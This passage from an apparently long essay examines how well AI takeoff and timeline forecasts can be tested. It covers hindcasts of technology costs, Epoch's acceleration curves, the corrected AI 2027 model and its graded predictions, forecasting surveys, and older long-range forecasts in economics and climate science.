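Other technologies have longer records than AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They forecast each product's cost by assuming that the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years would continue. They applied this rule from every possible starting year to every later year, which gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

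They also worked out how large the errors should be. They assumed that costs follow a random walk with a trend, so a lucky or unlucky year shifts the cost permanently instead of fading away. If a forecaster uses m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

in units of the estimated variance of the yearly changes. The term τ comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The term τ²/m is there because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, and a mistake in its slope takes her further off course every year. The fraction at the front corrects for having to estimate the variance as well. The next table gives the square root of the result, which is the typical size of an error relative to one year's normal random movement.

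| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

With five past changes, the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year. More data help most at long range because they reduce the error in the slope. Errors in the hindcasts did shrink with longer histories, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly.

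The real errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could explain this by assuming that part of each year's shock is repeated in the next year. They got a good match by setting that part to 0.63, though direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only 0.25. Choosing 0.63 because it matches the errors is accommodation, but fairly harmless, since they adjusted one number to fit more than 6,000 forecasts. There was also some evidence that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

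The test slightly favored the rule, because Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, and a forecaster in the past would not have had that record. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. But they report that the basic results did not depend on which data they included.

Their method gives a distribution of outcomes as well as a best guess. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and in 2015 they forecast that the decline would probably continue, but gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. AI forecasters can learn from how wide that range was, even with 33 years of data on one of the steadier improving technologies. Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in a typical year, but the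 random year-to-year variation was almost as large as the trend.

Including a possible cause of progress improved such forecasts only slightly. Wright's law says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, because manufacturers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this law with a plain time trend in hindcasts. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If production mostly grew at a steady rate, this is expected, because costs that fall with production then also fall steadily with time, and the two methods give almost the same forecasts. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly grew ten times as fast, but a record of steady growth cannot show which method would then be more accurate. Takeoff models are hard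 to test for the same reason, since their equations matter most when research effort suddenly grows much faster than before.

The 53 technologies give sceptics some support. Several of the trends changed direction or speed, but Farmer and Lafond found that these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. A forecaster who knew only this would expect AI trends to continue without a takeoff. However, none of these technologies could do its own research. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies that found computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may only be a good approximation for 50 years or less.

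### Epoch's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a similar method to AI. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. It compares eight curves for each measure.

| Curve | Form | What it means for progress |
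|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
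| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The time horizons are on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line for them means they double at regular intervals.

The researchers started with a short stretch of data, which for time horizons ended in January 2024. They fitted all eight curves to it and measured how well each one predicted later models. Then they added the next observation and repeated the process. They calculated errors for several distances into the future but decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the next six months, which kept them from picking whichever distance gave the most striking result. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by including only record-setting models or all the main releases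 from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

To test how stable the rankings were, Epoch removed single observations or blocks of data and checked whether another curve would have won. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split did best across those three, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then progress two to three times as fast as for other models. Epoch cannot say exactly what caused this, because within a few months companies had started using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic rewards), using more computing power when models answer questions, and getting models to reason in writing.

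On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not trained them for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks harder to check may not have sped up as much.

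Hyperbolic growth, which Epoch calls a "singularity" model, is the only one of the eight curves that reaches infinity on a particular date. It was not the best curve across the three accelerating measures, but several curves that bend upwards predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The study therefore supports the claim that progress sped up, but gives no good reason to expect it to become infinite on some date. Over six months, most of these curves give similar forecasts.

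The reasoning split also succeeded partly because of hindsight. Nobody in January 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because companies had not released any. Epoch's researchers included one because they knew what had happened since. Its success is good evidence that the pace changed when reasoning models arrived, but weak evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

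A jump followed by a faster straight line has different implications from continuing acceleration. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that the faster pace probably came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. He expected progress to slow again because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly once it made up most of their training. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the beginning of a takeoff, and the same past data fit both explanations.

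In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered the same problem after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026. On Anthropic's own capability index, Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index. Todd thought Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind, or might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, an increase it could not sustain. He doubted that AI assistance was the cause because he estimated that it was making AI research only about 1.2 times as fast.

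Todd also expected Mythos to have an 80% time horizon of around 6 hours, because scores on Anthropic's index had correlated with METR's time horizons. METR's figure in May was 3 hours 6 minutes. The relationship had fit earlier models well but overestimated this one by a factor of about two. One miss doesn't show that there was no acceleration, but fitting the relationship to known scores could not have revealed this error.

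### The *AI 2027* model in reverse

*AI 2027* published a timelines model in April 2025 without first checking how well it reproduced the past. In June the blogger titotal ran it backwards. The model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. It gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in Model B in the previous section. With these numbers, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

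The starting horizon does not affect that date. As titotal pointed out, an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would also reach an infinite horizon after 45 months. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that a much weaker AI should also start with a longer doubling time, because doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, not just as time passes. This is a sensible way to use the curve, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on getting the current doubling time right.

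In reverse, the rule makes each earlier doubling longer: 5 months, then 5.6, then 6.2. Two years before the start, the horizon would have been a little under a minute. But the model also included how much AI speeds up AI research, which Lifland estimated as a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 once AI could do all the coding. The code filled in the values between these two on a logarithmic scale. When titotal extended that line into the past, the factor fell below 1, meaning that AI made research slower than having no AI at all. With past research slowed down, the superexponential curve fitted the old time-horizon scores badly.

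The modellers replied that this was a bug. Lifland had meant to apply the logarithmic scale to the speed-up minus one, so that the speed-up could never fall below 1. The bug also affected future speed-ups. Halfway to full coding automation, the published code gave a speed-up of √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. Fixing this alone delayed the median date for a "superhuman coder" by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones of the team's own moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

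With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits the old scores much better, and the ordinary exponential fits the earliest ones worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was largely luck, because nobody had tested it before publication. By the rule about accommodation, the fit is slightly better evidence because the team did not choose the formula to produce it. Before looking at what the corrected formula gave for past years, the team also collected six people's estimates of how much AI had sped up research in those years.

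But a good fit is weak evidence when very different curves fit equally well. To show this, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's scores. They were almost indistinguishable on the existing data, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a time horizon of a few months. The modellers agree that many curves fit, but say they rely more on a conceptual argument: an AI that is better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if a finite amount of progress is enough to build one, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also expect long tasks to have more skills in common than short ones. A commenter on Todd's essay doubted this, because a junior developer who can finish a weeks-long task is not automatically as good as a senior one at planning a years-long project.

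In its reply, the team also warns against giving backcasts too much weight, because the old time-horizon scores are few and noisy and come from three different sets of tasks, and because a trend can always change. These concerns are reasonable. But if a bad fit to the past would hardly count against the superexponential curve, a good fit is hardly evidence for it, and the case for the curve depends almost entirely on the conceptual argument.

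The best-known chart from *AI 2027*, which showed a rising curve next to METR's scores, was a simplified illustration rather than output from the timelines model. The curve had a bug of its own and rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical run. Two of the scenario's authors later cited new results as consistent with it. The modellers point out that the real output would have made those results look like better evidence for short timelines. Even so, anyone checking a model against data should make sure that the model produced the curve on the chart.

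The critic titotal thinks people should not base important decisions on models with so little support. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's technical investigation but finds titotal too confident about the philosophical conclusions. The modellers argue that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

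In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. With median parameters, the new version predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 for the old superexponential version. The team divided the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
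| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
| Updated parameter estimates | 1 year |

The first row includes the bug that titotal found and a more basic mistake. The old model implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so doubling the research speed would double the rate of progress forever. The new model has diminishing returns. It keeps the superexponential curve, but each doubling now takes 8% less effective compute than the last in the median case, instead of 10%.

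A hindcast could have caught the bug, but probably not the mistake about diminishing returns. In the past, AI hardly sped up research, so models with and without diminishing returns would give almost the same history. Their results differ a lot only when AI makes research several times as fast.

### Scores that change and history that is missing

Even the data in a hindcast may differ from what a forecaster would have had at the time. The small example at the start of this section used METR's revised scores, and its forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 was 6% too high. On the old set of tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and o3 had one of 94 minutes. With those scores, the same extrapolation from an April 2025 cut-off gives 216 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 25% below its old-task score of 289. Only the old scores make this a fair test of what someone could have predicted in April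 2025, though the revised ones are probably better measurements.

The revision also changed the trend that a takeoff model has to match, cutting the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Extending a new benchmark back in time gets harder as old systems become unavailable.

People also choose benchmarks in hindsight. The benchmarks they still plot in 2026 are mostly those on which AI kept improving without reaching the maximum score. A forecaster in 2020 could not have known which these would be, and might have followed a benchmark that developers soon abandoned. Epoch AI says a shortage of benchmarks covering a wide enough range of models was the main limit on its analysis.

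Repeating a hindcast with many cut-offs does not make up for a short record. Forecasts from neighbouring dates share most of their data, so one surprising AI model can make a dozen of them wrong or right at once. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this problem by simulating many artificial histories of their 53 technologies, running the whole procedure on each, and checking whether the real errors were within the simulated range. AI forecasters could do the same, but with a single history and a few dozen models the range would be very wide. Epoch's first fits used as few as four or five data points per curve.

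The AI Futures Project mentions David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* as an example of extrapolating world output. The paper fits a single equation to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. In its model, a larger economy tends to grow faster because it can produce more of what growth depends on, including new technology. Random shocks push growth up or down. The fitted model implies that output will almost certainly become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be unstable, not as a literal forecast.

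Growth in recent decades was slower than the model implies. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output. World output has roughly quadrupled since 1970, so growth should have doubled, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 10%. Instead, it fell to about 3%. This could be a temporary shock, like many others in the past 12,000 years. Or the long-run pattern may have ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so that more output no longer led to more people and more ideas. AI could restore the link if it can do the work of researchers, but data from before such AI existed cannot show whether it will.

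No hindcast can test the part of a takeoff model that describes research done by AI, because AI has never done most of the research in any past period. The Industrial Revolution is perhaps the closest precedent for a lasting change in the speed of growth, but it took generations, and people did the inventing.

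## Track records of current and earlier forecasts

Unlike a hindcast, which shows only what a model would have predicted, a track record shows how well people forecast when they didn't know the outcome. Nobody has a track record for takeoff, but parts of some AI forecasts can now be checked against what happened, and researchers in other fields have checked forecasts that are decades old.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

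The scenario *AI 2027* gave many dated figures, so people could start checking it within months. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those figures with what happened, using a **pace multiplier**. A multiplier of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI had that valuation in October, after six months, which gives a multiplier of two divided by six, or about 0.33. Lifland later gave the project's own figure for valuation as 0.44, however.

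In February 2026 the project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It got results between 58% and 66% by averaging within categories of prediction and then combining the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which mostly grew as fast as predicted. For example, if those seven were at 100% of the predicted pace and the other eight averaged 53%, the mean of all 15 would be 75%. If computing power were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 53%, the mean would be 62%.

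The project gives computing power less weight because it is mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of it, and because capabilities can be tracked directly. This reasoning is good, and the weighting produced the less favorable figure. But the difference between 58% and 84% comes from opinions about which predictions matter, so more data of the same kind would not remove it.

In the scenario, takeoff lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the multiplier of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

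| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
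| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to computing power | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The software benchmark was one of the clearest misses. The scenario predicted that scores would rise 13 percentage points from 72%, but they rose only 2.5. Many of the descriptive predictions did better. The scenario predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming. The project judged this broadly right. It also acknowledged that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when published.

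Grading descriptive predictions depends heavily on the grader's judgment. One prediction in the scenario was that companies would update their models "frequently". The project counted this as correct, but a commenter thought it deserved a B or B-minus because he had taken "frequently" to mean daily or weekly.

A faulty curve on a published graph caused a bigger problem. By February, METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. The second figure is the fairer test of the model because the curve was wrong. Future grades could vary even more, depending on which version of the model is used. The original model's typical run at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the project's newer model,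 adjusted to run at the same speed, reaches about a year. A system with a two-month horizon at that point would be ahead of the original model's forecast and far behind the newer model's.

The lowest grade was for uplift in AI software research. The newsletter Second Thoughts reported that uplift was 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland objected in the comments. They had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, after a METR trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI tools. Kokotajlo said the uplift trend had about the slope they expected but started lower.

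Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.30 to 1.60 in a year, and it really rises from 1.10 to 1.35. Uplift gained 0.25 instead of 0.30, so it grew 17% more slowly than predicted. But a grader who keeps the forecaster's starting value of 1.30 finds a gain of only 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted pace. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower", but the calculation he described keeps the old starting value. The low grade therefore reflects a mistake about the present more than a mistake about growth. A mistake about the present is still serious for a takeoff forecast, which depends on how much AI already helps.

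In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the rise was real, since Lifland had already reported in the spring that revenue was further ahead of the scenario and that valuations had caught up with it. But the project had also removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. Removing the late-2025 predictions about computing power probably lowered the estimate. The scenario's largest remaining miss was on public concern about AI, and the project wondered whether it should have chosen a different survey to measure this. A different survey might be better, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after missing it is no longer testing the original prediction.

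At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The grading led Kokotajlo to move his forecast only one month earlier, which seems about right because the evidence depends so much on the choice of method.

The people who wrote the scenario also chose the measures, weights and verdicts, so Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) rightly calls the February exercise a self-assessment. The writers don't seem to have favored themselves, since they published a lower figure than they could have defended. The forecasting company FutureSearch offers a more independent opinion. Its forecasters had worked with the scenario's timelines models and expected superhuman coders later, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that the scenario had seemed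 far-fetched at the time but that many of its specific predictions now looked close to reality. He had taken part in the project, so he was not fully independent either.

An outside grader would also have to decide which forecast to grade, because the scenario has stayed the same while its authors have revised their own dates. They moved the dates later during 2025, and in April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in about three months. Frequent revision is good practice, but it lets a forecaster later point to whichever forecast turned out best, so a track record can only be built from forecasts with fixed publication dates.

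Kokotajlo's one older forecast of this kind is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI up to the present that he wrote in 2021. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, later judged on Astral Codex Ten that someone who didn't check the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. Kokotajlo concedes that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The record is impressive for a forecast written more than a year before ChatGPT, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers pay attention to this story partly because it turned out well.

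### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue in 2025

A survey avoids that selection problem if its organisers collect the forecasts before anyone knows who will be right. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress by the end of the year, and 421 did. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, usually for no more than five years. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The survey therefore tests a community with short timelines rather than forecasters in general.

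| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
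| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but some were less precise than they look. In December 2024, while people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors nearly cancelled out. On OSWorld, the developers changed most of the tasks in July, so the result measures something slightly different from what people had forecast.

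On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because all 149 intervals on a question like RE-Bench are scored against the same result. The table has at most seven independent results.

The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8-fold. The respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else, yet they forecast only about half the actual revenue.

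The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in three areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to measure skill well, but the results do not suggest that people who forecast benchmarks well can also forecast their consequences.

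Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39), so the results gave no reason to prefer either view.

Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded twelve public predictions about 2025 that individuals had made in the previous few years. She judged only one correct and one partly correct, and most of the failures overestimated AI. These overestimates included a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and a claim that AI would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. One failure was Taylor's own prediction, which underestimated AI. As she points out, people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to expect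 impressive AI, so her list does not show that forecasters in general are too optimistic.

### Experts and superforecasters after three years

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the opposite mistake. They answered in 2022, before ChatGPT. Most of their questions concerned dates decades away, but some resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The next table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI achieved.

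| Achievement by mid-2025 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

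Both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depend on language models improving much faster than people expected in 2022, so they are closer to one observation, with a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65. Even a ratio of between 2 and 4 is useful evidence against relying on superforecasters for questions about AI, particularly since the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel still asks them when AGI will arrive.

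Across all resolved questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups overestimated how fast some climate technologies, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air, would advance.

The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views of the long-run risk of extinction. Readers therefore can't settle the dispute over extinction by siding with the participants who have scored best so far.

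This doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. With the tournament's 169 participants, chance alone often produces a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A few dozen questions also measure each person's skill poorly. If only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected real skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and long-run views would appear as about 0.13, which the institute could easily have missed.

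### Forecasts that have had decades to resolve

Many older forecasts have passed their dates, but Luke Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much from them when he reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He did the review in 2019 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on its own forecasts.

Many earlier forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and nobody can say whether it came true. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to score, and was about 3% too high. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right statistics. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 or over, the available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

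Most forecasters did not say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple baseline. The forecasters often had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their answers. When some people did better than others, the studies could rarely show why.

Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, which treated every forecast as a claim about when an event would first happen. This produced so many odd verdicts that he advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. His last concern was relevance, since a good record in one kind of forecasting may not carry over to another. His review shows that most past forecasters did not write long-range forecasts in a way that lets anyone check them, so it does not show that such forecasts fail.

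Philip Tetlock's research is the main exception. In the 1980s and 1990s he collected forecasts from political experts on precisely worded questions, with horizons of up to 25 years. Muehlhauser checked the numbers behind Tetlock's often-quoted remark that expert accuracy declined toward chance within five years, and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. In Tetlock's later tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as they were four months before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year ahead.

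The 25-year forecasts reached their end dates only recently. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) analysed predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change. They chose these questions because nuclear status and borders rarely change, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so subject knowledge can sometimes improve a forecast 25 years ahead. But forecasters can do well on slow-moving questions by expecting little change, and a takeoff would be a very large change.

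Statistical models have longer records than experts because researchers can use them for hindcasts. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simple models on ten economic variables, such as growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries over about 150 years. They started with 48 years of data and forecast each variable's average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Each forecast was a range meant to contain the true average 68% of the time.

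The best model depended on the kind of variable. Economic growth tends to return to a long-run average after a shock, so a model in which shocks fade works well. Interest rates can drift for decades, so a random walk, in which shocks last, suits them better. The table shows how often the ranges contained the actual value in the typical series, with the middle half of all series in brackets.

| Period forecast | Variables that return to an average, with fading shocks | Variables that drift, with a random walk |
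|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably well-calibrated models exist for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, but not 50. This is an achievement for such simple models, since the data cover two world wars and the Great Depression. The long-range evidence is thin, though, because a series of about 150 years contains at most four separate 25-year tests and two 50-year ones.

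The accuracy of the ranges depended heavily on the choice of model. When a model with a fixed average and no lasting shocks was applied to the drifting variables, its 10-year ranges contained the truth only 13% of the time. Applying a random walk to variables that return to an average produced ranges that were too wide, containing the truth 95% of the time. AI forecasters also have to decide whether the effect of a fast year will fade or permanently raise the level of progress, but METR's time-horizon series goes back only to 2019, and economists needed much longer records to tell these cases apart.

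Past predictions about AI have a poor reputation. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones people were still making.

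Because of a spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and people still repeat this. AI Impacts later found that the column they had read as showing who was an expert recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

The failures are also less informative than they seem. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every predicted arrival date that had passed by then had to be too early. Someone who predicted in 1970 that it would arrive in 2030 had not failed, but could not yet count as a success. The same is true of any invention: until it appears, every prediction that has come due is wrong. The failed predictions show that confident experts have been badly wrong about AI before, but not how often a prediction of 2030 or 2040 will be wrong.

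### Telling a wrong model from wrong inputs

When a forecast fails, it helps to know which part was wrong. Climate projections, for example, combine a physical model with assumptions about future emissions. If emissions grow more slowly than the modeller assumed, the projection can overestimate warming even if the physical model is right.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared the projected warming with the observed warming, and 10 of the 17 were consistent with it. Then they corrected for the inputs by comparing warming with **radiative forcing**, the change in the earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, in watts per square metre. They calculated

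implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

for each model and for the real world. The number 3.7 is roughly the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming that goes with a doubling. By this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade while forcing rose by 0.6 watts, and the real figures were 0.2°C and 0.4 watts. The projection was 50% too high, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model's physics was right. The middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projection similarly overestimated warming by about half, mainly because methane and the gases that damage the ozone layer increased less than he had assumed. The correction can also count against a model, since one that projected the right temperature with twice the real forcing would have an implied response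 of half the true value.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, known as "biological anchors", is a good AI forecast to test in this way. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when someone could afford it. Its median date was around 2050. What a developer can afford depends on three inputs:

effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

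In a retrospective that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander compared the inputs to Cotra's model with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. A tenfold improvement takes almost nine years at 30% a year and about two at 200%. After five years, the lower rate underestimates efficiency by a factor of 3⁵/1.3⁵, or about 65, which is enough to make the forecast date badly wrong however good the rest of the model is.

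Cotra based her estimate mainly on a study of how much less computation developers needed over time to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones like this. Cotra had also rounded the rate down, and had said she was least certain about this part. An earlier critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, had warned that such a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses. He mainly doubted a different input, the price of computation, but Alexander thinks his general point was right.

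So far this looks like Hansen's case, in which a reasonable model gave a wrong forecast because its inputs were wrong. But climate scientists could compare each model's corrected output with measured temperatures. Correcting the efficiency figure in Cotra's model only moves its date for transformative AI earlier, and nobody can check that date yet. Her most important assumption, how much computation transformative AI needs, remains untested.

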